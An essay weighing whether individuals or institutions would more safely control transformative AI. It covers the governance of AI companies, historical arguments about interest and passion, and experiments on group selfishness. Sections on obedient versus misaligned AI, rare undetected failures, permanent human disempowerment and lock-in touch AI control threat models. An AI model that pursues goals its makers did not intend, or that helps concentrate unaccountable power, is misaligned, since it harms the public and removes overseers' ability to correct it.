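# Whether individuals or institutions are safer holders of power over transformative AI

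## Who could hold power over transformative AI, and what "safer" means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy, military power and government at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, would be its extreme form. Much research on the dangers of these systems concerns whether people could control them. A smaller body of research assumes they could, and considers what happens to everyone else when one person, company, board or state directs the AI.

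People who would rather have an institution hold power over transformative AI often argue that outsiders can predict an institution because it acts on interest, the steady, calculated pursuit of advantages such as profit, budget or survival. A person, they argue, also acts on passions such as anger, pride, fear or affection, without calculation. The usual reply is that groups can behave more selfishly than their members would alone, and that a decent person might use great power better than a committee. Neither position is clear until "individual", "institution" and "safer" are defined.

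### What a holder decides

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. With AI, most of that ability lies in deciding what developers train a system for, who may use it, and what those users may do with it. The holder of power is the person or body that has the final say on these decisions.

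*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that once AI systems run throughout the economy, government and military, the goals their makers trained into them will become the main force shaping the future. In the profile's invented example, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees American AI. The council's AI advisers all run on Apex's technology and quietly favour Apex, so Apex's executives hold the power that formally belongs to the council.

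Access can be just as lopsided, since developers already run some models that they do not release to the public. Developers and states can also each claim the right to decide how a model may be used, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors, reports that the US defence department and Anthropic fell out over the terms of use for Anthropic's Claude models. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Anthropic sued, and in late March a court halted the government's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

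### The assumption of obedience

The comparison between individuals and institutions assumes obedient AI, which does what its holder intends rather than acting on its own values. The essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* describes this idea fairly precisely. An obedient system follows both the intent and the wording of the principles, regulations and instructions it receives, including in work too complex for humans to check. It is also faithful, meaning that it gives people who probe it an accurate account of its reasoning and actions. The system doesn't have to care about humanity or refuse harmful orders. On this view, it can also be far more intelligent than its holder and still do as it is told.

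That is why the holder's character matters so much. Human staff sometimes refuse to comply, or they leak information. The essay's examples are Mark Felt, the FBI official who leaked to reporters during Watergate, Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a missile warning as a false alarm. A government is unlikely to deploy AI that would act as they did.

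If the AI is not obedient, different qualities make a holder safer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates human misuse, which may begin with a system working as intended, from misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers did not want, and argues that the two need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards. A holder's good intentions do little against a misaligned system. The holder has to notice the trouble and stop in time, which depends on caution, technical skill and freedom from competitive pressure, so a well-meaning board that is desperate to beat a rival could do worse than a careful autocrat.

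*Machines of Faithful Obedience* also describes an in-between case, an "uncanny valley" in which AI is obedient enough for companies to deploy but fails in rare situations that nobody discovers until too late. In that case, the holder's motives and competence both matter. The essay also proposes that AI in government should follow the constitution and other laws ahead of any official's instructions. Such a system would obey the institution rather than the person running it. This looks promising, but it works only if that person cannot have the system retrained.

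### Two tests

An individual holder is one person who can direct the AI without anyone else's consent and whom nobody can in practice remove. An institutional holder is a body that decides through rules and offices, where decisions need the consent of several people and others can replace the office-holders. Real cases can be classified by whose consent the decider needs to act and who can remove the decider.

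The answers can conflict. A chief executive may be able to give orders without a vote, even though the board can dismiss them. A hereditary monarch may be impossible to dismiss but need parliament's consent to raise a tax. Most real holders of power fall somewhere between individual and institution, so a scale describes them better than two separate categories.

Legal form is a poor guide to where a holder belongs on the scale. A company has directors, officers and bylaws, and so looks like an institution, but if one shareholder has most of the votes and can replace any director who refuses him, he effectively controls the board's decisions. A dictatorship may have a committee that can remove its leader, as the Soviet party leadership did when it voted Nikita Khrushchev out of office in October 1964. Stock-exchange labels do not help much either. SpaceX and Anthropic both count as a "controlled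 company" under Nasdaq rules, SpaceX because Elon Musk has most of the votes and Anthropic, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, because an independent trust has power over its board.

### Where the present holders stand

SpaceX, the rocket company that has merged with the AI developer xAI, is closest to the individual end. Musk held 85.1% of its votes at the time of its May 2026 filing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) gives more than 82% after the share offering, based on the amended prospectus of 3 June. Critics of the arrangement calculated 79% of the votes on 42% of the equity, in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The differences hardly matter for either test. Musk elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares and the remaining directors through his combined votes,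 according to SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so he would have to vote against himself, as the critics' letter points out.

This is unusual even among founder-led companies. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that the board normally decides whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. In early 2024 Musk described wanting less control than this at Tesla, his car company. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes him on the stake he wanted there, about 25% of the votes, which would give him influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned".

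According to the same article, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, holds about 13% of the company's shares and 60% of its votes. He fits Bebchuk's ordinary pattern, in which the directors could dismiss him but he could soon use his votes to dismiss them. Having to remove the directors is one more step than he would need at SpaceX, but probably not much of an obstacle.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control its parent company, Alphabet. In 2025 they held just over half of the shareholder votes, through shares that carry ten votes each, while a hired chief executive ran the business. Neither founder had a majority alone, so they could overrule the other shareholders only if they agreed with each other. This is a weak form of shared consent, but it is more than Meta has.

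Company records in early 2025 gave Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a large majority stake in the company. But a Chinese founder may still need the consent of officials, even when no other shareholder can overrule them. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public.

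Anthropic is harder to classify. It became a public company on 19 November 2026, with five classes of stock, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

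Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast that founder share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore normally needs the support of three of the other six, who include his sister Daniela, the company's president. Each founder also has ordinary shares that carry 1.6% of total votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote alike, they control about 61% of total votes, including the founder share.

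Even so, they cannot simply vote out the trust's directors. The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei, because it can act only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. The strength of the trust's majority depends on one seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board with three directors from the trust, three from the shareholders, and a seventh whom the trust nominates but whose appointment or removal needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On either reading, Anthropic passes both tests as an institution, though a small one, and its seven founders may not form their opinions independently after working together for years.

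At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, all but two of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the directors are largely supervising themselves. The board can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The legal power to remove a chief executive may therefore not be enough to remove him in practice.

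OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must legally balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This duty has a limited effect on the two tests. Experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The duty may influence what directors think they ought to do, but it does not require them to get anyone else's consent.

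The US government meets both tests for an institution, with some large exceptions. A president can direct the armed forces and federal agencies without a vote, but needs Congress for money and can lose in court, as the Anthropic dispute showed. Voters can remove a president after four years. Congress can do so sooner with a majority of the House of Representatives and two thirds of the Senate, but it never has.

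In China, the Communist Party's Central Committee formally elects the general secretary, who leads a standing committee of senior party leaders. On paper, he therefore needs others' consent and can be removed. But in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term as both president and general secretary. It is difficult to know from outside whether his colleagues could remove him. He seems closer to the individual end than a US president, but his placement there is less certain than Musk's at SpaceX, because the company's prospectus shows whether Musk can be removed.

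### Four meanings of "safer"

The simplest meaning of "safer" is lower expected harm, which is the average harm a holder of power would cause across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

"Safer" can also refer to variance, which is how widely outcomes spread around their average. A holder with low variance is easier to plan around but can still be consistently bad. Narrowing the spread removes unusually good outcomes along with terrible ones.

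Some people care mainly about the chance of the worst outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki list human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment could happen without an acute disaster, even while people live in material comfort. For anyone who thinks such outcomes outweigh everything else, a small difference in their probability matters more than a large difference in everyday competence.

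Finally, a holder may be safer because others can correct its mistakes more easily. This depends on constraints, meaning anything that lets someone other than the leader block, delay, expose or reverse a decision. The opposite is lock-in, where some goals or rulers stay in force for a very long time because nothing can dislodge them. Stead and Hobbs include lock-in in their definition of extreme power concentration, which requires that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the resulting order.

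These meanings can conflict. As a hypothetical example, suppose harm runs from 0 to 100, with 100 as a permanent catastrophe. A single ruler is usually benign but has a 5% chance of being disastrous, while a committee reliably does moderate damage.

| | Single ruler | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | 2 (95% chance) or 100 (5% chance) | 10, for certain |
| Expected harm | 6.9 | 10 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 21.4 | 0 |
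| Chance of the very worst | 5% | 0% |
| Who can correct a mistake | The ruler, at once | The members, by a vote that takes months |

The ruler is safer on average, but the possible outcomes vary more and the worst case is worse. If the ruler's chance of disaster were above roughly 8%, the committee would be safer on average too, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell in advance whether a ruler's chance was 5% or 10%.

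Either a single ruler or a committee could be better at correcting mistakes. A ruler can reverse a bad order the same day if he recognises the mistake. If he does not, nobody can make him reverse it, whereas a committee member who sees a mistake can at least try to persuade the others.

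## The argument that interests make organisations predictable

Outsiders who can predict what a holder of power will do have time to prepare for it, and they may be able to change the decision with an offer or a threat. The argument that institutions are safer because they are more predictable has five steps, although the last is usually left unstated.

1. Passions change from day to day and differ from person to person.
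2. Interests are steady, and outsiders can work out what they are.
3. Organisations filter out their members' passions and act on interests.
4. Others can therefore foresee what an organisation will do, bargain with it and deter it.
5. A holder that others can foresee, bargain with and deter is safer.

The first two steps are more than three centuries old. They began as claims about people, and especially about princes.

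### "Interest will not lie"

The economist Albert Hirschman traced the history of the idea of interest in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). Christian theologians had long condemned the pursuit of gain as a deadly sin. According to Public Books' *B-Sides*, writers began to promote it during the wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries as a check on political ambition and religious fanaticism, passions they thought more destructive.

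In 1638 one of these writers, the French Protestant leader Henri, Duke of Rohan, wrote that princes command peoples and interest commands princes. He added that a prince might be mistaken and his counsellors corrupt, but interest itself would never lie. Rohan meant this mainly as advice to rulers, who would not go wrong if they correctly calculated the advantage of their state. Hirschman showed how English writers turned the remark into a maxim, "Interest will not lie", and saw predictability as a further benefit. When a man follows his interest, other people can anticipate his actions almost as well as if he were perfectly virtuous.

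The English journalist Marchamont Needham tried to use the maxim for political forecasting. England had executed Charles I in 1649 and become a republic, but by 1659 some people wanted to bring back the king's son. Needham argued against them in a pamphlet called *Interest will not lie*, which covered the royalists, the Presbyterians, the army, Parliament, the City of London and several other groups. He claimed to prove that every party except the Catholics had a real interest in keeping the son out. Within a year Charles II was on the throne, with the help of many people who, according to Needham, had an interest in opposing him.

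One bad forecast does not refute step 2, the claim that interests are steady and readable. Needham had also long written for the republic's government and had his own reasons for wanting that answer. But the forecast shows how the step can fail. Either the parties misjudged their interests or Needham did, and an outsider in 1659 had no sure way of telling which. Needham's defenders could reply that restoring the king must have served those parties after all. The historian Thomas Macaulay mocked this kind of reply in 1829 because it reduces "people follow their interest" to the claim that people do what they would rather do. Using interests to predict what people will do requires being able to state those interests beforehand.

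Step 1, that passions change, had better support. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf observed in 1673 that people want many different things, and that the same person often hates today what he wanted yesterday. John Locke applied the complaint to rulers. He thought freedom under government meant not having to obey the "inconstant, uncertain, unknown, arbitrary will of another man".

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that the desire for gain worked on all people at all times. Yet he still called it a passion, which weakens the contrast between interests and passions that the argument depends on. Some passions are steady, and a ruler with a lifelong hatred of a neighbouring country may be easier to predict than a company that changes its strategy every year.

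The Scottish economist Sir James Steuart went further in 1767, arguing that nobody could govern a people who had all stopped acting from self-interest, because each person would have a different idea of the country's good and many might ruin it while trying to help. Similarly, two people who both want the best for humanity might use superintelligence in opposite ways, and outsiders might find it easier to predict a third who only wants money.

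Steuart and the French philosopher Montesquieu also hoped that interest would restrain rulers, since arbitrary government would damage the commerce on which a ruler's wealth depended. Hirschman thought such hopes too optimistic, according to *Homo Politicus* (2016). He also thought that Steuart and Montesquieu had impoverished the understanding of human psychology by reducing every motive to interest.

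### From princes to offices

Most of these claims concern individuals. Needham wrote about an army and a parliament, but he treated them as groups of people with a common stake. He did not claim that joining Parliament made people less passionate. Step 3, in which the organisation itself removes the passions, is a later addition.

Hume made part of this argument in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). The power of the crown always belongs to one person, he wrote, and people differ in ambition, ability and courage, so a power that is too great for one king may be too small for the next. Checks between large assemblies work more regularly, he argued, because we can presume that their members are always nearly equal in capacity and virtue. This argument from averages gives a reason to expect one parliament to resemble the next, but it doesn't rule out a parliament in which most members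 are furious about the same thing.

Max Weber's *Bureaucracy* (1921) describes an actual filter, the modern office. Each official has fixed duties and limited authority to give orders. Officials follow general rules that anyone can learn, keep written files, and separate the office's money and correspondence from their own. They are loyal to the purpose of the office, whereas a feudal vassal was loyal to a lord.

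In an excerpt reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber argues that a bureaucracy becomes more perfect as it eliminates "love, hatred, and all purely personal, irrational, and emotional elements which escape calculation". He adds that this quality particularly suits capitalism, because businesses need to calculate how officials will act.

Suppose a manager at an AI company is angry with a journalist and wants to use the company's best model to search through her private life. He has to state a purpose on a form. A colleague in another department, who has never heard of the journalist, compares that purpose with a list of permitted ones, which does not include acting on personal anger. The request stays on file, where an auditor may find it.

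However, Weber was describing a model, and real offices match it to different degrees. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, explains that his readers, not Weber, made the term a synonym for traditional bureaucracy. Even in the model, officials share an *esprit de corps*, and this group pride and loyalty is a kind of passion.

Weber's own account also exposes a more serious gap in step 3. He writes that an official is usually a small cog in a machine that only the people at the very top can start or stop. The machine will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying army only has to replace the senior officials. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to see the ministers he had made dependent on him carry on much as before.

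The filter therefore restrains subordinates but may not restrain the leader. Office rules can stop a clerk from acting on a grudge while ensuring that staff promptly act on the leader's. Obedient AI would make the organisation carry out orders more reliably without making the leader any calmer. For step 3 to hold at the top, the leader must also need other people's consent to act.

### Whose interest, and who can see it?

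Even where the filter works, outsiders have to identify the interest that remains. Weber thought that officials who claim to serve "reasons of state" usually have some freedom to decide what those reasons are, and that the bureaucracy's interest in its own power decides doubtful cases. He also observed that bureaucracies keep their knowledge and intentions secret wherever they can, partly to protect themselves from criticism. Both observations count against step 2. Outsiders may know that an AI company wants profit without knowing which plan its managers think most profitable, or what the managers have learned about the dangers of their latest model.

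Hume's essay shows how an outsider can choose the wrong interest. In his day the House of Commons controlled the government's supply of money, so it could have taken the crown's powers one by one by attaching a condition to every grant. An observer who considered only the interest of the House as a body would have predicted that it would do so, but it had not. Hume attributed this to the many offices and honours the crown could give away. He thought the members who wanted them, together with the honest members, were numerous enough to protect the constitution.

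Interests still explained the result, but they were the members' interests rather than the organisation's. To predict what an AI developer will do, an outsider would need to know what its directors, founders, investors and senior staff each stand to gain, and which of them can get their way. That is much harder than knowing that companies seek profit. It may still be easier than judging one person's mood, because shareholdings and contracts leave records.

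### Passions in public bodies

Cardinal de Retz, a leading figure in the French civil wars of the mid-seventeenth century, accepted that interests were the best guide to people's intentions. But he thought a shrewd politician would also study their passions, because these influence the most important affairs of state, often without the participants noticing. His objection limits step 4, because predictions based only on a government's interests will be right much of the time but may be wrong in the most important cases.

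Alexander Hamilton attacked step 3 in *The Federalist 6*, written in November 1787 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. Opponents claimed that separate commercial republics would live together in peace, since trade softens manners and war is expensive. Hamilton replied that republics "are administered by men", just as monarchies are, and that popular assemblies often act from rage, resentment, jealousy and avarice. He also denied that commerce had made nations more peaceful, because he thought the love of wealth was as domineering a passion as the love of power or glory.

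His examples include Carthage, a commercial republic that started the war that destroyed it, and the Dutch, who fought the English furiously for control of the sea. He wrote that Britain had fought almost as many popular wars as royal ones. The public and its representatives had several times pushed monarchs into wars, or kept them there, against the monarchs' inclinations and sometimes against the state's real interests.

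Hamilton described two ways that passion can affect an assembly's decisions. Sometimes the whole assembly becomes angry, and sometimes its members trust a few individuals whose private feelings influence what it decides. He blamed the length of one war against France partly on English hostility to the French, and partly on the ambition and avarice of a favourite commander, the Duke of Marlborough. The second way seems more likely in a company whose directors admire its founder. The directors may be calm and follow the correct procedure, but still approve something the founder wants out of anger.

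Hamilton's list is fairly weak evidence. He chose the cases to win an argument, and he gives no count to support his claim that Athens and Carthage went to war as often as neighbouring monarchies. The list does show that institutions have passions, but step 3 requires only that they have fewer than individuals do. Laboratory experiments that compare groups with individuals are better suited to testing such claims.

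Hamilton was also describing assemblies that debate and vote, while Weber was describing offices that apply rules. A large AI developer contains both. Its compliance department may filter out passion very well, but decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model go to a board or a chief executive, who may have no rules to apply.

### Hobbes on changeable assemblies

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, that an assembly could be unpredictable even if none of its members felt any passion. A monarch's decisions, he wrote, are only as inconstant as human nature, but an assembly's are also subject to "an inconstancy from the number". If a few supporters of a decision stay away, or a few opponents make a point of attending, the assembly can undo today what it concluded yesterday. Hobbes added that a monarch cannot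 disagree with himself, while the members of an assembly can disagree to the point of civil war.

Suppose a board of nine votes five to four to delay releasing a model. At the next meeting, two of the five are absent, and the board votes four to three to release it. Nobody has changed their mind, but an outsider who knew every member's interests would have predicted the wrong outcome unless they also knew who would attend.

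Procedural rules can remove much of this problem. If the board needs six votes to reverse a decision, the four opponents cannot do so no matter who is absent, though a mistaken decision also becomes harder to reverse. Hobbes's objection to steps 3 and 4 is therefore strongest against bodies with loose rules and narrow majorities.

Another of Hobbes's arguments for monarchy supports the case for assemblies. A monarch can take advice from anyone, in secret and long before he acts, while an assembly is too large to keep its discussions private. Hobbes counted secrecy as an advantage to the state, but outsiders who want to foresee what the state will do are better off with an assembly, because its discussions leak.

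Hobbes also argued that private and public interest coincide most closely in a monarch, because no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. If that is right, a monarch who follows his own interest will govern both predictably and well. But the argument assumes that the king needs his subjects to work and fight for him. A ruler whose AI systems could do both would have much less self-interested reason to care whether his subjects prospered.

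### When rivals can read each other

Step 4 is that others can bargain with a holder whose interests they know, which is true only if there is something to bargain about. Rohan's Europe had two great powers, France and Habsburg Spain, and he thought their interests were opposed. A French minister who understood Spain's interest could prepare for what Spain would do, but could not expect an agreement that left both countries better off.

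The race to build superintelligence could produce a similar conflict if the winner can permanently dominate everyone else. Being predictable might then make an attack more likely, because a government that is sure its rival will disable its defences as soon as the rival's AI is ready has a reason to attack first. Most rivals do share some interests, such as avoiding an accident that would ruin both of them. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much worse off the loser would be.

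Hirschman also noted that being hard to predict can be an advantage, a point he found in the English satirist Samuel Butler. A government that wants to deter an attack may prefer to leave its response uncertain, and a company may bluff about how advanced its models are. In these cases being unpredictable serves the organisation's interests, which counts against step 2. Individuals can bluff just as well, so the objection does not show that they are safer holders. It may favour institutions slightly, since a bluff is harder to keep up when a dozen directors and their staff know about it.

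### Predictable but unsafe

Step 5, that a predictable holder is a safer one, can fail even if all the other steps hold. Hume gave one reason, which is that people are generally more honest in private than in public life and will go further for their party than for themselves. Honour normally restrains them because they care what others think, but when many people act together, each can count on his own side's approval and soon learns to despise the other side's complaints. Since a senate decides by majority, a self-interested majority makes the whole senate act as if none of its members cared about the public.

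Hume was generalising from the politics he knew, without measurements. But if he was right, the filter in step 3 removes shame and pity along with anger and pride. The organisation might then be easier to predict than its members because they have stopped restraining themselves. Hume did not expect interest to serve the public good unaided, so he proposed a constitution that assumed people were knaves and divided power so that each body's interest would push it towards the public good.

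A second reason is that an organisation can have a steady interest in doing something dangerous. Hamilton traced many of the wars between Britain and France to each country's desire to supplant the other in commerce and its fear of being supplanted, and an AI company in a race has the same two motives.

Imagine two companies that are about to release equally powerful models. Each can wait six months for safety tests or release at once. If one releases first, it earns 100 and the other earns 20. If they release together, now or later, each earns 60. Skipping the tests carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the company 50, because it would go bankrupt, and would cost everyone else 5,000. The expected cost of an accident to a company that skips the tests is therefore 5, which gives these expected profits:

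| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 60 | 20 |
| Company releases now | 95 | 55 |

Releasing now earns a company 35 more whatever its rival does, so anyone with the table can predict that both companies will skip the tests. Each will then impose an expected cost of 500 on the rest of the world. Both companies would prefer a joint delay, which would earn them 60 each instead of 55. But if they only promised each other to wait, each would gain 35 by breaking the promise.

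Predictability is valuable here if someone can act on it. A government that catches every offender can stop both companies from skipping the tests with any fine above 35. If it catches only half of them, the fine has to be above 70. If no government can enforce a fine, or if the companies' AI has made them too powerful to punish, they will still skip the tests, even though this was predictable.

Now suppose that one company belongs to a founder who is equally likely to wait because he fears an accident or to release at once because he hates his rival. Without a fine, he is harder to predict than the profit-seeking company, but he creates a 5% chance of an accident, compared with the company's 10%. A reliable fine of 36 makes the profit-seeking company wait, which cuts its risk to zero, but the founder's risk stays at 5% if he hates his rival enough to pay it.

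## Whether groups decide more selfishly than individuals

To test on a small scale whether organisations filter out passion, researchers can give the same decision to individuals and to small groups. Psychologists and economists have done this for decades, mostly with games in which two sides earn money. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose what standard game theory predicts. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviewed 25 years of studies and reached much the same conclusion.

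The standard prediction assumes players who know what they want, calculate correctly and care only about their own payoff. A group could come closer to it by understanding the game better, by caring less about the other side, or by expecting the other side to be greedy and protecting itself. All three count as acting on interest, but if a board controlled powerful AI, outsiders would welcome it understanding its situation better and not it caring less about them.

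### Dividing a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. A purely self-interested responder would accept any amount above zero, so a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. But Kugler and colleagues report that individuals offer about 40% on average and often reject offers below 30%.

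Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv had groups of three play the ultimatum game, with each group agreeing on one decision. Charness and Sutter report in their article's *Suggested further reading* list that the groups demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individual proposers did. The groups also seemed to accept smaller offers, though there were too few cases to be sure.

A low offer may reflect greed or a better guess at what the other side will accept. The dictator game rules out the second explanation, because the recipient has to take whatever the proposer gives. One experiment with this game found that groups of three gave almost 40% less than individuals, but another found no significant difference between pairs and individuals. Kugler and colleagues point out that the pairs talked face to face and collected their money in front of the other participants, whereas the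 groups of three talked by computer. If that explains the difference, groups are selfish partly because their members feel unobserved, which is a reason to worry about boards that meet in private.

It is also unclear which members determine what a group does. In the experiment with pairs, the more generous member had more influence. In an ultimatum experiment by Christopher Robert and Peter Carnevale, the most competitive members had the most influence. Participants in that experiment kept making lower offers when they later played alone, so deciding in a group may change how people behave afterwards.

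### Trusting the other side

In the trust game, the first player can send some of his money to the second. The experimenter multiplies it, often by three, and the second player returns as much as he likes. A self-interested second player would return nothing, so a self-interested first player would send nothing. In practice, individuals send about half of what they have and get back about 95% of what they sent.

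Charness and Sutter describe two experiments that compared groups with individuals in this game. In one, groups sent significantly less than individuals but returned only slightly less. In the other, groups sent about as much but returned significantly less. Groups weren't more cooperative in either experiment, but the first suggests that they are less trusting and the second that they are less trustworthy. The difference would matter for an agreement to slow AI development. If the parties don't trust each other, the agreement needs a way for each to check what the other is doing. If they can't be trusted, it also needs penalties.

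The centipede game tests trust over several turns. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. Stopping ends the game and gives the player who stops the larger share of a pot, while passing makes the pot grow. A player who passes loses out if the other then stops. A self-interested player would stop on the last turn, so the other should stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. Individuals rarely follow this logic. In one set of 662 games, the first player stopped at once in only 37.

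Groups of three stopped significantly earlier than individuals, though they did not fully follow the logic either. When the same researchers kept the pot the same size, groups made fewer reasoning errors and were less altruistic. Groups therefore seem to differ from individuals in both understanding and generosity. When the pot grew, stopping early reduced the two sides' combined earnings.

### Competing with another group

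Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses to cooperate or compete. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) used a version in which each side gets 60 if both cooperate and 40 if both compete. If only one competes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each side earns 20 more by competing, whatever the other does. The two AI companies that skipped safety tests faced a similar incentive.

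*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games that mix shared and conflicting interests. Groups generally competed more than individuals did. The gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, and when group members made one joint decision rather than separate ones.

The gap was also larger when the two sides could talk freely. According to Kugler and colleagues, conversation makes individuals much less competitive, but groups are less likely to believe each other. Talks between two AI companies may therefore achieve less than a private conversation between two founders.

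On the other hand, the gap was smaller when the opponent reciprocated than when the opponent always cooperated. This supports the argument that outsiders can bargain with an organisation and deter it if they are able to retaliate. However, a holder of superintelligence might not face anyone able to do so.

An older experiment that Wildschut and Insko describe comes closer to that situation. The stronger side could gain 9 points for itself by taking 30 from the weaker side, which could do nothing in return. Groups of three still competed more than individuals. The stronger side had nothing to fear, so greed is the likelier explanation for the difference. In another experiment, one group could confiscate the folded-paper figures that two other groups had made. It earned more than they did and, in the researchers' words, treated them with "remarkable callousness".

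Wildschut and Insko's experiment compared equal and unequal power among 398 students at the University of Southampton. Groups competed more than individuals in both cases, and the gap did not change significantly. Players with more power competed more, whether they played as individuals or in groups. AI that gave its holder power over others might therefore make either an individual or an institution behave worse.

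This is weaker evidence about groups than it first appears. The researchers told some students that they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority, but each student made a single choice alone, without speaking to the other members. The experiment tested how people act when they think of themselves as part of a group, rather than how a group acts after discussion. It could also have missed a small change in the gap.

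### How responsibility thins out

One explanation for why groups decide more selfishly than individuals is that each member feels less responsible for the result. This can happen even when everyone votes openly and understands the consequences, because a single vote rarely decides the outcome. Economists call a voter pivotal if changing their vote would change the outcome.

Suppose nine directors vote by majority on whether to release a dangerous model. Each would suffer guilt worth 100 if his decision caused the release, but gains goodwill from the founder worth 20 by voting yes. A director deciding alone would refuse. On the board, his vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. If each of them has a 70% chance of voting yes, independently of the rest, this happens about 14% of the time. His expected guilt falls to about 14, which is less than 20, so he votes yes. If all nine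 reason this way, the vote is unanimous, and no director could have changed the result by voting no.

The argument applies only to directors who measure their guilt by what their vote changes. Someone who thinks it wrong to support a harmful decision at all has the same reason to vote no on a board of nine as on a board of one. The argument also requires the founder's goodwill to depend on how each director votes, so a secret ballot might help.

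Experiments partly support the idea. Groups compete more when a majority vote hides each member's choice, which Kugler and colleagues connect to a "shield of anonymity". But they describe another experiment in which a single member who wanted to compete led the whole group to do so in more than half of cases, so that member did affect the outcome.

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested what happens when group members have to answer for their choices. They seated 236 female students in cubicles, three on each side of a room. Each student talked by video for a minute with the person opposite and then played the prisoner's dilemma once. Some played as individuals and others as members of a group of three that would share its earnings. Some expected to discuss their choices afterwards with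 the two people on their own side, and the others expected to stay anonymous. The table shows how often they chose to compete.

| | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the choice with their own side | 14% | 50% |
| Expected to stay anonymous | 17% | 26% |

Group members competed about twice as often when they had to face their own side as when they were anonymous, and the gap between groups and individuals was significant only in the first case. Group members were also far more likely than individuals to believe that the people on their side wanted them to compete. The finding that accountability widened the gap only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.041), so it needs replication, though earlier experiments that tested only group members had results in the same direction.

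*Groups more or less than the sum of their members* (Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs, 2016) seems to conflict with this. It proposes that groups do best when members are individually identified and responsible, and worst when they are submerged in the group. But both could be right, since a group that performs well for itself may treat outsiders badly. Directors who must explain themselves to shareholders may prepare more carefully for meetings and also take more risks at the public's expense, so it matters to everyone else whom the directors answer to.

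Groups often delegate decisions to one person, but that person may still be under pressure to favour the group. Wildschut and colleagues describe an experiment in which leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than either individuals or leaders who answered to no one. They also cite research finding that negotiators who are accountable to the people they represent make fewer concessions and are less likely to reach agreement. These results complicate the case for institutions, because a board that can dismiss its chief executive may make him tougher on rivals even if it restrains him within the company.

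### Selfish but not always predictable

If these results hold outside the laboratory, an institution will usually act more from calculated self-interest than a person would, and will be less generous and less trusting. The experiments do not directly show that institutions are easier to predict, because they mostly compare average behaviour. A group can be more selfish than an individual on average even when its particular decisions are harder to predict.

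In the Southampton accountability experiment, individuals were further from the selfish prediction than group members but easier to predict, because nearly all of them followed a norm of fairness. When players expected to discuss their choices, 86% of individuals cooperated, compared with about half of group members. The pattern is similar in the ultimatum game, where the median offer from individuals is half of the pot.

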